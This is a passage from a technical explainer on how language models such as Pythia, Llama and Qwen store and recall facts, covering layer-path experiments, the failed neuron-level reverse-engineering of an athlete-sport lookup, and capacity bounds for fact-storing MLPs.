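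Google DeepMind tested a stronger hypothesis, that early layers only process nearby tokens, on ordinary text from the Pile, a large collection of training documents. The researchers ran Pythia on a long passage and recorded the residual stream at one token, then ran it again with only the last few tokens of the passage. They subtracted the average vector from both results, because features common to all tokens would otherwise make the vectors look alike, and measured their cosine similarity. A similarity of 1 would mean that the earlier text did not change the vector's direction.

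With five tokens of context, the similarity was high in early layers and declined gradually between layers 0 and 10. It was much higher than with the current token alone, so early layers combine neighbouring tokens. But even with more context it usually stayed below 1, and at layer 0 it was often below 0.95. As a rough guide, Google DeepMind suggests squaring the similarity. If a vector held 100 independent pieces of information, a similarity of 0.9 would mean about 81 were unchanged. Punctuation and common words such as "and" changed most when the earlier text was missing, while fragments of words changed least.

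Early layers therefore specialise in local processing only to a degree. This is consistent with the idea of multi-token embeddings, since the model can look up a name and process other context at the same time. But the first six layers are also used for tasks other than lookup, so a circuit made of whole layers includes many weights that have nothing to do with athletes.

### Searching for a path fact by fact

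In Pythia, Google DeepMind found one set of layers for 1,500 facts with the same relation. Hochman and colleagues instead searched for the layers a model needs to recall each fact, across many relations. They studied Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers), using 2,000 prompts per model from CounterFact, a dataset by Meng's team. Each prompt has a one-token answer that the model predicts correctly.

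They treat a whole layer, attention and MLP together, as one step of computation on the subject's tokens. A path is a sequence of such steps after which the model gives the right answer. A path is minimal if removing any step would make the answer wrong, but it need not be the shortest possible.

The search begins with an operation called lock. Take the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", with the answer "German". To lock layer 9, the researchers copy the vectors at "Angela Merkel" after layer 9 and use them to replace the vectors at the same tokens in every later layer. The later layers can still read these vectors but can't change them. The earliest layer that the researchers can lock without changing the answer is the one after which the subject's vectors need no further processing, which is layer 9 in this example.

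A second operation, isolate, tests whether the layers before that point are necessary. It uses a second prompt with the same relation and a name of the same type and length but a different answer, such as "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", which gives "English". For a candidate path, the procedure is as follows:

1. The first layer of the path receives the original embeddings of "Angela Merkel", even if it would normally receive the output of several earlier layers.
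2. Each later layer of the path receives the output of the previous layer of the path.
3. Every layer left out in between receives the vectors for "Bill Gates" instead.

If the model still answers "German", it did not need information about Merkel from the layers left out. Using the Bill Gates vectors is a stricter test than skipping those layers, because later tokens can attend to these vectors, which could lead the model to answer "English".

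The search then builds a path greedily, making each jump as long as possible. In the example, the embeddings of "Angela Merkel" can go straight into layer 4 but no higher, because at layer 5 the model answers "English". From the output of layer 4, the longest jump that works is to layer 8. The search continues until the model can answer from the vectors the path has produced, with no further processing of the subject. At every step, it also checks that the model still gives the same answer when the researchers lock the vectors at the point found earlier.

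The last layer needed was 4.61 on average for Llama and 7.97 for Qwen. Some facts needed processing up to layer 15 or even 20, but the averages agree with the early-to-middle layers reported in the previous studies. The average path, counting the embeddings as its first element, had 5.91 elements in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen, so a typical fact needs about five layers in Llama and seven in Qwen.

The study's title calls the process "non-contiguous", which fits Qwen better than Llama. In Qwen, 78.6% of paths skip at least one layer, and the average path skips two. In Llama, only 33.1% of paths skip a layer, and the rest run unbroken from the first layer. The average Llama path uses about 4.9 of the 5.6 layers up to its end point, counting layer 0.

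Hochman and colleagues conclude that facts are distributed over several layers, and call the usual picture of facts stored in specific MLPs "simplistic and misleading". Their experiment shows that several layers are necessary, but a layer can be necessary without storing any part of the fact. They acknowledge that a layer in a path may retrieve information, prepare the subject's vectors for retrieval, or convert the result into a form that later layers can read. In Pythia, attention in the first two layers has to join the tokens of a name before any MLP can recognise it, so we should expect a path of several layers even if a single MLP held the fact.

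### Is the final vector enough?

If the early layers produce a finished multi-token embedding, later layers should be able to work from it alone. Hochman and colleagues tested this by giving all later layers the vectors from the end of the path and every earlier layer the vectors for the other name. Llama gave the wrong answer in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56.1%, so the final vectors were often not enough. They were almost always necessary, however. When the researchers replaced them, and those in all later layers, with vectors for the other name, both models failed in over 99% of cases.

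In the cases where the final vectors are not enough, other tokens must also be reading the subject at intermediate stages. A further test found that 50.1% of Llama's paths and 63.8% of Qwen's have at least one layer that must pass correct information about the subject to later tokens. For about 15% of paths, this happens at layer 0, which the researchers did not expect because the model should not have computed the attribute by then. The three steps evidently overlap. Conflicting information may also cause some of the failures, since the earlier layers in this test contain information about Gates instead of Merkel.

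In another experiment, Hochman and colleagues looked for a point at which the model has identified the subject separately from its attributes. They inserted the vector at the subject's last token into a different prompt, designed to make the model write the name of the entity the vector represents. For names with several tokens, this recovered the full name somewhere along only 12.9% of Llama's paths and 9.1% of Qwen's. The result gives little support to the idea that, during enrichment, the model first identifies the subject as Angela Merkel and then looks up "German", although it might represent her identity in a form that this test cannot decode.

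### Alternative and hybrid paths

The search described so far has to finish by the layer that lock identified. When the researchers removed this restriction and let it run to the end of the model, it found a different path for 80.1% of prompts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. The averages are:

| | Llama, first path | Llama, alternative | Qwen, first path | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer needed | 4.61 | 13.93 | 7.97 | 18.06 |
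| Length, with embeddings | 5.91 | 9.47 | 7.97 | 10.47 |
| Layers skipped | 0.7 | 6.46 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| Wrong answers when only the final vectors are available | 44.5% | 76.6% | 56.1% | 76.9% |

The alternative paths finish about ten layers later and skip many more layers. This is partly due to the method, since a search that always takes the longest jump tends to go deep when nothing stops it. The depth also depends on what the skipped layers receive. In a variant, Hochman and colleagues gave them the subject's most recent vectors from the path instead of the Bill Gates vectors. The length of the paths hardly changed, but the alternative paths now ended at layer 17.73 in Llama and 20.87 in Qwen. A fact seems to need a fairly stable amount of processing, which can happen at different layers.

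The researchers also joined the beginning of a fact's first path to the end of its alternative path. At least one such hybrid worked for 35.4% of prompts in Llama and 32.8% in Qwen. Where hybrids worked, a few layers from one path could sometimes replace a larger or smaller number from the other. This suggests that layers pass along the subject's vectors in a similar enough format for one layer to replace another, at least sometimes.

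The greedy search tried only a small fraction of the possible layer combinations and looked for just two paths per fact, so Hochman and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound on redundancy. A more serious limitation is that every alternative path comes from an intervention. There is no evidence that the model uses these deeper layers to enrich the subject in a normal run, and the researchers allow that the paths may be "degenerate remnants of the training process". A layer that can process Merkel's embeddings when someone feeds them in directly may not do anything similar with its usual input.

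The figure of five to seven layers per fact isn't directly comparable to the layer count of the circuit in Pythia, though the two seem close. Google DeepMind fixed one set of layers and accepted errors on some athletes, while Hochman and colleagues let the set change from fact to fact and required the right answer every time. Heatmaps show that layer use also differs between relations. Some broad relations, such as the continent a place is on, need fewer layers than specific ones, such as a company's headquarters, though the ranking isn't consistent between the two models. A circuit for all 2,000 prompts that kept every layer in each fact's path would be larger than the circuit for a typical fact. Where a fact has several minimal paths, researchers also have to decide whether to count one or all of them.

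## Attempts to reverse-engineer the lookup in the early MLPs

Google DeepMind simplified the athlete circuit to try to explain its central step completely, down to individual neurons. In that step, a five-layer MLP maps an athlete's first name and surname to a sport. It is 86% accurate on the filtered set of athletes, far above chance. Its weights come from a language model trained on ordinary text, so the lookup is not a toy example. But the researchers say they "mostly failed at the ambitious version of this goal".

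Nanda and colleagues chose facts because they expected to find superposition there. There is always one more fact to learn, so a model gains from storing facts compactly. Overlap between stored facts also does little harm, because the model never has to recall Michael Jordan's sport and Babe Ruth's sport at the same token.

Whatever its design, the network has to compute a logical AND, since the answer depends on the first name being Michael and the surname being Jordan. A single neuron can do this. Let m be 1 if the first name is Michael and 0 otherwise, and let j be the same for the surname Jordan. The neuron

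ReLU(m + j − 1)

outputs 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for everyone else, because ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Pythia uses GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU that can do nearly the same. A network with one such neuron per athlete would be easy to read, but it would involve no superposition. The researchers therefore looked for designs that share neurons between athletes, and tested two.

### Single-step detokenization

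Detokenization means turning a string of tokens into the concept it stands for. In the single-step version, each neuron computes an AND for a whole set of athletes, and each athlete activates many neurons. With t for Tim and d for Duncan, one of these neurons might compute

ReLU(m + t + j + d − 1)

This neuron outputs 1 for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan and 0 for Michael Smith. It also wrongly outputs 1 for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan, and it has to promote the facts about both real players at once. The design still works because each athlete activates a different set of neurons. The neurons in Michael Jordan's set all promote basketball, while their other effects vary and largely cancel out.

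On this hypothesis, every important neuron reads the name directly and writes facts directly. The five layers would work side by side, so one wide layer could in principle replace them. To test this, the researchers cut the connection between each pair of MLP layers by replacing the earlier layer's input to the later one with its average. They left the earlier layer's direct effect on the attention heads intact. Performance dropped significantly, especially when they cut connections from MLP 2, so later layers use what earlier layers produce.

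The damage was clearer in the loss than in the accuracy, which is normal when many components contribute to the same answer, because removing one rarely changes the model's top answer. The researchers treat the result as weak evidence, however, because MLP 2 might do something trivial, such as doubling the surname's vector for every name, and later layers might have adapted to it. Cutting the connection would then do damage even though MLP 2 had computed no intermediate result.

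Single-step detokenization also implies that the same neurons should matter for every fact about a person, since the model has to recognise the same name each time. Google DeepMind researchers tested this with nine facts that Pythia knows about Michael Jordan, including his sport, his team, the Chicago Bulls, his league, the NBA, his shirt number and his part in the film *Space Jam*. They replaced each neuron in MLPs 2 to 6 with its average value, one at a time, and recorded how much the log probability of each answer changed. For each pair of facts, they then checked whether the neurons that mattered for one also mattered for the other.

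The correlations were very low, except for a moderate one between the year the NBA drafted Jordan (1984) and the year he played at the Olympics (1992), perhaps because both answers are years. The test covered only one athlete, and other neurons may partly compensate when one changes, which could hide a shared role. The results are also consistent with a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which each neuron recognises the name but supplies only some of the facts.

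The most direct test asked where the AND happens. For a given athlete, let A mean that the first name is Michael and B that the surname is Jordan. The researchers defined the non-linear excess of any number in the model, such as a neuron's activation, as

E(A and B) − E(not A, B) − E(A, not B) + E(neither)

where E is the average over names of that type. The excess is zero if the number is a sum of one part for the first name and one for the surname. For a clean AND it is 1, and for an OR it is −1. The neuron ReLU(m + j − 1) shows how the measure works:

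| Name | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 1 | 1 |
| Keith Jordan | 0 | 0 |
| Michael Smith | 0 | 0 |
| Keith Smith | −1 | 0 |
| Non-linear excess | 1 − 0 − 0 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 |

The excess rises from 0 to 1, so this neuron computes the AND itself. If a neuron's input is already 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for the other three names, its excess is 1 both before and after the activation function, so it only passes on an AND from an earlier layer. The change in excess therefore distinguishes neurons that compute an AND from those that relay one.

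The team computed the averages over roughly 10,000 names, made by combining about 100 first names with about 100 surnames. For each athlete, they kept the neurons whose excess increased across the GELU, counting any negative excess before it as zero. They multiplied each increase by the neuron's direct effect on head 20 in layer 16, the head behind the probe, and added up the results. If single-step detokenization were right, this sum should account for the whole excess in the probe's output, but the median share was about 23%.

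So most of the AND seems to reach the head through neurons whose input already contained an AND. The researchers advise some caution because the measure is a difference of differences of differences and involved many subjective choices. They say the results were robust to these choices. The measure also misses neurons that compute an AND using the slightly negative part of the GELU curve, but attempts to correct for this left the share far below 100%. I put more weight on this test than on the other two because it measures the disputed step directly. It rules out single-step detokenization as the whole mechanism, but some neurons might still work that way, and they could account for the 23%.

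### A neuron for baseball

Most of the computation was spread thinly over many neurons, but a few neurons had a recognisable role. The clearest was neuron 6045 in layer 5. Given a random baseball player and a random other athlete, it activates more strongly on the baseball player about 89% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The neuron also affects the answer, promoting baseball and suppressing football through head 20 in layer 16. The full model's loss on baseball players rose from 0.167 to 0.284 when the researchers held the neuron at its average value, and to 0.559 when they set it to zero. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 85%, 75% and 57% for the right answer. That is a large effect for one neuron out of 50,000, though the model still usually answers correctly without it.

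It is less clear whether the neuron looks up the sport or just amplifies a signal from earlier layers. Its input weights have a cosine similarity of 0.456 with its output weights, so it partly responds to the direction it writes. Neurons like this seem to be common. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) compares input and output weights in 12 models and finds that neurons that reinforce what they detect dominate the early-middle layers, although these models use gated MLPs, unlike Pythia.

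Google DeepMind then removed three directions from the neuron's input weights: its own output direction and two directions through which head 20 reads baseball. The neuron still ranked baseball players above other athletes 83% of the time, down from 88.7%. It therefore does more than amplify baseball in the format the head reads. But earlier layers might represent baseball in some other format, and the neuron could be amplifying that.

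The neuron also responds to things other than baseball. In news text, it was active in baseball contexts and to some extent for other sports such as cricket. On Wikipedia, it also responded to "External" in "External Links" and to "goal" in "football goalkeeping". A commenter on the post suggested that the response to "goal" makes sense if the neuron works against American football, since goalkeeping belongs to soccer. That might be right, but it does not explain the response to "External".

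### Hash and lookup

If names had convenient representations, one could easily build a neuron that detects baseball players by setting its input weights to the sum of the players' vectors. At the start of Pythia's lookup, this fails for the same reason a linear probe does. A neuron that responds to both George Brett and Babe Ruth must also respond to George Ruth or Babe Brett.

Under the hash-and-lookup hypothesis, the first few MLPs solve this problem by hashing the names, which means mapping them to random-looking outputs so that similar names do not get similar outputs. Suppose the early layers map each full name to a unit vector h(name) that is orthogonal to all the others. A neuron with input weights h(George Brett) + h(Babe Ruth) then outputs 1 for either player and 0 for George Ruth. Later layers can use a separate set of neurons for each attribute, which would fit the low correlations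 between the nine facts about Michael Jordan.

Only the lookup layers would store the facts. Even an MLP with random weights should hash fairly well, since hashing only requires destroying structure, and the hash should work as well for invented names as for famous ones. The researchers did not expect the strict version of this hypothesis to be true, because even if training produced it, further training would probably make the codes of known names more distinct from the rest. They tested it anyway because its predictions are clear.

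To test a prediction about when the sport becomes readable, the team trained a linear probe on the residual stream after each layer, using 80% of the names, and tested it on the other 20%. The held-out names are essential because the residual stream has 2,560 dimensions and there were at most 1,200 training names, so a probe could fit the training set almost perfectly even if the codes were random. The probe can do well on new names only if baseball players have something in common that basketball players lack.

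If the early layers only hashed names, athletes who play the same sport would have nothing in common in their representations. Accuracy at classifying the sport should then stay flat through the hashing layers, at the roughly 50% that the name tokens alone allow (random guessing gives 33%), and jump when the lookup begins. Instead, accuracy rose fairly smoothly through the layers, with a marked increase between layers 4 and 5 that the baseball neuron only partly explains. The supposed hashing layers therefore also add information about the sport. This rules out a clean division into hashing layers and lookup layers, but layer 5 may still specialise in lookup to some degree.

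Another test compared names the model knows with names it does not. The researchers combined all the one-token first names and surnames in their data and measured the length of each MLP's output vector. A pure hash should treat all these names alike, but known names produced longer outputs. The difference already appeared in MLP 1, which the simplified circuit leaves out. Google DeepMind thinks this layer may help later heads detect that a name belongs to an athlete. The result is only weak evidence against hashing in a broader sense, because a model could hash frequent names more efficiently without storing facts about them.

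A third experiment supported the hypothesis. If an MLP treats a name as the sum of its parts, swapping two surnames should make no difference to the total output. The researchers took known names A and B, such as Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, and swapped surnames to get C and D (Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan). They then computed

|MLP(A) + MLP(B) − MLP(C) − MLP(D)| / |MLP(A) + MLP(B) − MLP(C′) − MLP(D′)|

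where C′ and D′ are arbitrary unknown names. The ratio is 0 if the layer is linear in the two parts of the name. It is about 1 if the swapped names are no closer to the originals than random names are.

For most layers, the ratio was between 0.6 and 0.7. In the residual stream, which also carries the original sum forward, it rose from about 0.3 after layer 2 to 0.5 after layer 6. Any nonlinear layer breaks linear structure to some extent, so the researchers compared these results with MLPs whose weights they had shuffled at random, which reached only 0.2 to 0.4. Training has therefore made these layers better at separating a full name from its parts. The result was much the same when the experiment started from unknown names, as expected if the layers do this for any pair of tokens.

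The researchers also tested whether the baseball neuron responds to information specific to individual players. From each athlete's vector, they removed the part that lay in the space spanned by the vectors of the other 1,500 or so athletes, which took away about 60% of the dimensions. When they applied the neuron to what was left, it ranked baseball players above other athletes about 60% of the time. This seemed to be evidence of player-specific information, but they later realised that a signal shared by all baseball players could also explain it. If every baseball player's vector is the same baseball direction plus a lot of individual noise, the other athletes' vectors may not capture that direction exactly, so some of the shared signal could survive the removal.

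Google DeepMind's best guess is a partial version of the hypothesis, in which early layers mostly hash but also begin to represent the sport, and later layers strengthen that representation. The evidence fits this version, but much of it would also fit many other mechanisms. The researchers point out that few results could count against the hypothesis once it allows some lookup in the hashing layers and some hashing in the lookup layers.

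### The argument from memorisation

After these results, the Google DeepMind team asked whether the lookup had any interpretable intermediate steps to find. They illustrate the problem with two sets of coloured dots. In one set, the dots form nine clusters arranged like a checkerboard, and a dot's cluster predicts its colour. In the other, the colours are random, so the only way to know a dot's colour is to memorise it. An explanation of a network that learned the checkerboard could use clusters as an intermediate step. For the random dots, as for the athletes, no feature shared by many examples helps predict the answer, so the only way to describe an intermediate step is to list its value for every dot.

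Such lists exist even for an image classifier, if we consider only the 70,000 handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset. But the classifier also has a shorter description, in terms of edges and curves. The argument therefore depends on the claim that memorised facts have no shorter description.

The argument allows one exception, the answer itself. "Plays baseball" applies to many athletes and is relevant, and a rough version of it may appear before the lookup is complete. The smooth rise in probe accuracy and the baseball neuron look like cases of this, so they count against pure hashing but not against the argument. The signs of intermediate steps between layers don't contradict it either. An early neuron might compute an AND that is true of Michael Jordan and 40 unrelated athletes, and later neurons might depend on it. That would be a real intermediate step, but knowing about it would not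 help us predict anything about any other athlete.

I think the weakest step in the argument is the move from individual features to the whole mechanism. The argument doesn't rule out a method that has a short description even though none of its intermediate results has a meaning. Strict hash and lookup would have been an example, because two sentences could explain everything except the contents of the table. The tests ruled out only the strict versions of two such methods, which leaves many others.

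One of these possibilities is a vote among weak, independent classifiers. The researchers see no efficient way to search through such possibilities, since each hypothesis they reject has similar alternatives that are harder to test. They also doubt that a correct hypothesis would be very useful if its intermediate results weren't meaningful. As another option, they suggest estimating which training documents taught the model a given fact. That would explain why the model gives an answer but not how it computes it.

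Real facts also have more structure than random dots, because they are related to each other. In one of the team's examples, every dot has a colour and a shape, and blue dots are nearly always circles. Neither property is predictable from the dot's position, but memorising them together should take less capacity than memorising them separately. Similarly, anyone who plays for the Chicago Bulls also plays basketball in the NBA. If Pythia made much use of this, I would expect Michael Jordan's sport, team and league to depend on some of the same neurons. The test with nine facts showed little sign of that, although it covered only Jordan and removed only one neuron at a time.

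### How much the failure proves

Nanda and colleagues caution that a great many accounts of what the neurons do would fit their data, because they had 1,500 facts with three possible answers and a network of about 50,000 neurons. They also expect that Pythia knows more than 50,000 facts. A neuron that looks like an arbitrary mixture of athletes might have a clearer role across all those facts, or it might have nothing to do with athletes.

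The task is not pure memorisation, because names give some clues to the sport. A probe on the name tokens reaches 50% accuracy, which roughly indicates how informative these clues are, though a nonlinear method could perhaps extract more from them. The part of the network that uses these clues could still have meaningful intermediate steps.

A toy model would avoid both problems. The team trained networks of one or two MLP layers to map pairs of integers to random labels, a task that is pure memorisation and for which it could generate unlimited data. It reports that these networks were no easier to interpret. These results could have been the best evidence for the argument, but the post that was supposed to present the experiments doesn't include them. A reader called LawrenceC pointed out the omission, and later added that the researchers had told him privately that they left the results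 out because they were uniformly negative. Without the details, readers can't judge how hard the team looked or what it would have counted as success.

The researchers spent six to seven months of full-time work on the problem and say they have essentially given up. They suspect that the lookup may be fundamentally uninterpretable but are "nowhere near the point where we can confidently rule it out". They advise treating the early MLPs as a black box that produces multi-token embeddings, and studying what those embeddings contain and how later layers use them. They acknowledge that this approach makes it harder to check whether one has found all the facts that the MLPs add.

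One reader replied by asking whether the five layers might all do the same computation in different arrangements of neurons, with each layer making the answer more certain. Nanda answered that cutting the connections between the layers does damage, which should not happen if they work in parallel. LawrenceC largely accepted the pessimistic conclusion. He noted that language models can often reproduce canary strings, which are random character sequences placed in documents to detect whether a model has trained on them, and that these strings seem to have no useful features. He thought the remaining hope is that researchers can understand the interesting parts of a model's reasoning without understanding how it memorises.

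In a review about a year after publication, Nanda called the results "fairly negative" and said they had moved him away from trying to fully reverse-engineer models. He admitted he was biased but still ranked the circuit analysis among the studies of factual recall he trusted most. He had seen little work that built on it, and he suggested approaches such as transcoders as a better direction.

### Features instead of neurons

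Sparse autoencoders and transcoders both replace neurons with units that are easier to interpret. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites an activation vector as the sum of a few of them. A transcoder approximates an MLP's output from its input, using a much wider layer in which only a few features are active at once.

Nanda and colleagues did not try sparse autoencoders on the athletes but doubted that they would solve the problem. They expected that the autoencoders would find features for the first name, the surname and the sport, and perhaps "is Michael Jordan" if the dictionary were extremely large. These features would show what the vector contains before and after a layer, but not how the layer computes one from the other. If a feature is spread over many neurons, it passes through many separate GELUs, and what each GELU does depends on all the other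 features that affect the same neuron, so one would still have to understand every neuron in the layer.

Transcoders avoid this difficulty because they leave the neurons out. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) gives an idealised account of the result, showing how a single MLP could recall facts about Michael Jordan. The first matrix detects that the features "Michael" and "Jordan" occur together and activates a feature for the whole name. The activation function suppresses weak accidental matches. The second matrix then adds everything associated with the name, such as "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player". In the simplest case, a single weight between two features stores a fact.

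Beckmann calls the last step feature recall and contrasts it with feature combination, in which a network detects a circle, for example, by assembling edges. Mathematically they are the same operation, since we can read any matrix multiplication either way. To tell them apart in practice, he proposes a connectivity ratio for each output feature k:

CR_k = max_i |w_ik| / Σ_i |w_ik|

Here w_ik is the weight from input feature i to output feature k. If one input has a weight of 9 and two others have 0.5 each, the ratio is 0.9, which suggests recall. Ten equal weights give 0.1, which suggests combination.

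In this work, nobody has tested the ratio on a trained model, and I think it fails for the athletes. If a model stores 500 basketball players in this way, the feature "plays basketball" has 500 incoming weights of similar size, so its ratio is about 0.002. The criterion would therefore classify a plain case of recall as combination. The ratio would work better for attributes that only one subject has.

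The idealised account also assumes that every feature has its own neuron. Beckmann argues that superposition does not undermine the account, because a weight matrix maps any direction to a definite output, even one that matches no single neuron. That is true of each matrix separately, but the AND depends on the activation function between the two matrices, which applies to each neuron individually. His reply therefore explains how the model retrieves facts once it has recognised Michael Jordan, but not how it recognises him, which is the problem Google DeepMind failed to solve.

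Ameisen and colleagues' graph of the same prompt is a real example of this approach, but it is less tidy than the idealised version because the lookup is inside a single box at "Jordan". Their substitute for the MLPs is also only an approximation. The interpretability company Goodfire reports in *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* that its best substitute has 79 active features on average and a token accuracy of 59%, which it describes as consistent with Ameisen and colleagues' results. If token accuracy means agreement with the original model's top prediction, the substitute's top prediction differs about two times in five.

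I don't think transcoders change the conclusion about the neurons. They can turn an unreadable table into a readable one, with an entry for Michael Jordan linked to his sport and his team, which is useful for finding out what a model has stored. But the readable table still needs an entry for every athlete, so the explanation is no shorter, and we still don't know how the original neurons produce the same result.

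*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as sparse autoencoders do. On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, a circuit of about 100 neurons was enough. This makes it less likely that neurons are the wrong units to study. However, agreement mostly follows a rule, so the same neurons can serve thousands of sentences. A hundred neurons might also be enough to recall one athlete's sport, but the model might use a different hundred for each athlete.

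### Working with the weights

Another way to study the lookup is to find which weights hold the facts, without interpreting neurons or features. In a comment on the work of Nanda and colleagues, Roger Dearnaley suggested retraining the five MLPs on the full list of athletes with one athlete's sport changed, while penalising any change to the weights. The weights that changed would show how widely the model spreads a single fact, and repeating this for many athletes might distinguish hypotheses such as hashing and voting. Nanda replied that the method has the same weakness as ROME, since training might leave the old fact in place and cancel it out elsewhere.

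Goodfire's *understanding memorization via loss curvature* measures, without inserting new facts, how the average loss over a dataset changes when the weights move slightly in a given direction. The average rises sharply if many examples depend on that direction, as they do for general mechanisms such as attention. It hardly changes if only one memorised passage does, even though the loss on that passage may rise a lot. Goodfire uses this difference to separate the two kinds of direction, then edits the weights to suppress memorisation.

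This is close to asking which parts of a model have to grow when it learns more facts. But the method sorts directions by how many examples use them, so well-known facts may fall between shared machinery and rarely used facts. Michael Jordan's sport comes up in many documents, so the weights behind it may look more like shared machinery than the weights behind a rare quotation do. Even a perfect separation would only let us identify and count the weights that store facts, without explaining how a name selects the right fact.

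## How many parameters a table of facts needs

The number of facts and the number of possible answers are enough to calculate the minimum number of weights that a set of arbitrary facts takes up. This minimum applies to any mechanism, so one can calculate it without knowing how a name selects a fact.

### The counting bound

Suppose a model has to store F facts, each with one of V possible answers. There are V^F different tables it might have to learn. Two models with the same architecture and identical weights give identical answers, so a model that can learn any of these tables needs at least V^F different settings of its weights. With W weights of b bits each, it has 2^(bW) settings. Therefore

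2^(bW) ≥ V^F, which means W ≥ F · log₂V / b

Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) give a general form of this result in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*: with a constant number of bits per weight, the number of weights must grow at least in proportion to F log V.

The condition on bits per weight matters because some theoretical constructions memorise N facts with only about √N weights. But Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) point out in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that each of those weights needs about √N bits of precision, so the total number of bits is still proportional to N.

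Storing the sports of the 1,500 athletes in Pythia takes at least 1,500 × log₂3, or about 2,400 bits (300 bytes), if we treat the three possible sports as equally likely. The five MLPs that Google DeepMind studied have about 262 million weights (51,200 neurons with 5,120 weights each). At 2 bits per weight, a typical measured rate for trained transformers, they could hold about 220,000 times the information in the athletes' sports. A million facts with 10,000 possible answers each would need about 13.3 million bits, or 2.5% of the five layers' capacity at the same rate.

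So storing the sports can't be the reason the circuit is so large, and a circuit made of whole layers is a very poor estimate of how many parameters these facts need. But the bound doesn't imply that about 1,200 weights in Pythia hold the sports and the rest do other things, because the model can spread each fact over many weights that it also uses for other facts.

The same counting supports Google DeepMind's claim that a pure lookup has no explanation shorter than its table. There are 1,024 times as many possible tables as there are descriptions ten bits shorter than a table, so if every table is equally likely, the chance that a table has such a description is at most 1 in 1,024.

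### Overlapping keys and crosstalk

The bound is only a minimum, and a real network might need far more. The simplest network to compare with it is the linear associative memory behind ROME, a sum of products of values and keys:

W = Σ vkᵀ

Retrieval is exact only when the keys are at right angles to each other, and a space with d dimensions has room for only d such keys. With more keys, retrieving one fact also retrieves parts of others, which is called crosstalk.

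A two-dimensional example shows how facts stored in the same matrix interfere. The first output number is the score for basketball and the second is the score for baseball. Michael Jordan has the key (1, 0) and the value (1, 0), for basketball. Babe Ruth has the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value (0, 1), for baseball. Adding the outer products of each value with its key gives a matrix with the rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying this matrix by Jordan's key gives (1, 0.6). The 0.6 is crosstalk from Ruth's fact, and it equals the dot product of the two keys. Basketball still has the higher score, so the memory returns the correct sport.

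If we add another baseball player, George Brett, with the key (0.8, −0.6), the output for Jordan becomes (1, 1.4), because Jordan's key overlaps with Brett's by 0.8. The memory now returns baseball for Jordan, though it's still right about Ruth and Brett. No other matrix gets all three right, because Jordan's key is exactly 0.6 times Ruth's plus 0.8 times Brett's. Any linear memory that ranks baseball first for Ruth and Brett must also rank it first for Jordan. Similarly, a linear probe can't separate real names from swapped ones.

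In many dimensions, random keys overlap much less. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, worked out how many facts a d × d matrix can hold when all keys and values are random and each fact has its own answer. Their informal version of the argument is short:

1. The right answer gets a score of about 1.
2. Crosstalk from n facts gives each wrong answer a random score with a standard deviation of about √n/d.
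3. The right answer must beat the highest of n − 1 such scores, which is about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above zero.
4. Retrieval therefore breaks down when √(2n ln n)/d reaches 1, or d² = 2n ln n.

Barnfield and colleagues prove that this threshold is sharp for large n. With slightly more than 2n ln n weights, some matrix almost certainly retrieves every fact, and with slightly fewer, almost certainly none does. The plain sum of products may need more weights, but they prove that it works above 8n ln n.

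For d = 1,000, the formula gives about 46,000 facts, compared with 1,000 for keys at right angles. Superposition allows this because the right answer only has to get the highest score, so small errors in all the scores do no harm. Each fact picks out one of n answers and so contains log₂n bits. At the threshold, the memory therefore holds 1/(2 ln 2), or about 0.72, bits per weight. A single matrix with no neurons thus comes within a constant factor of the counting bound.

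The athletes do not fit these assumptions, because many of them share a sport. Nichani and colleagues note that if many keys share an answer, the capacity of a linear memory can drop from about d² to about d. In the example with Ruth and Brett, both sources of crosstalk pushed the output toward the same wrong answer, and with 1,500 athletes and three sports this would happen constantly.

### MLPs written by formula

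An MLP can reduce crosstalk because its neurons are nonlinear. Nichani and colleagues constructed an MLP with m neurons and d input dimensions that stores a number of facts proportional to md, up to logarithmic factors. Its input weights are essentially random, and a formula sets its output weights so that the crosstalk between two keys is a power of their overlap. With the third power, the crosstalk on Jordan from Ruth and Brett in the example above would be 0.6³ + 0.8³, or about 0.73. This is less than 1, so the memory would return basketball, which no matrix could do.

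They also studied a whole one-layer transformer whose prompts contain a subject and a relation among irrelevant tokens. They proved that it can answer every question if the number of either its attention weights or its MLP weights grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts. Storage capacity alone therefore doesn't explain why a model would keep facts in its MLPs. The proof assumes that no two relations share an answer, so a capital is never the answer to a question about a president.

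This work showed that storage can grow in proportion to the number of weights, but its guarantee is loose. According to Dugan and colleagues, the construction could still store fewer facts per weight than the optimum by a factor of up to about (log F)¹¹, which exceeds a trillion for a million facts. The gap is much smaller in practice, but still large. In Dugan and colleagues' blog post *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, the earlier construction needs over 100 times as many weights as a trained MLP.

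Dugan and colleagues closed most of this gap by splitting the MLP into an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns each key into a short code whose length is proportional to log F. The decoder is a linear map that expands the code into a full output vector. Such short codes are enough because random projections can compress F vectors into about log F dimensions and still leave them distinguishable. The encoder then has to produce only about log F numbers for each of F keys, so the number of weights can grow as F log F.

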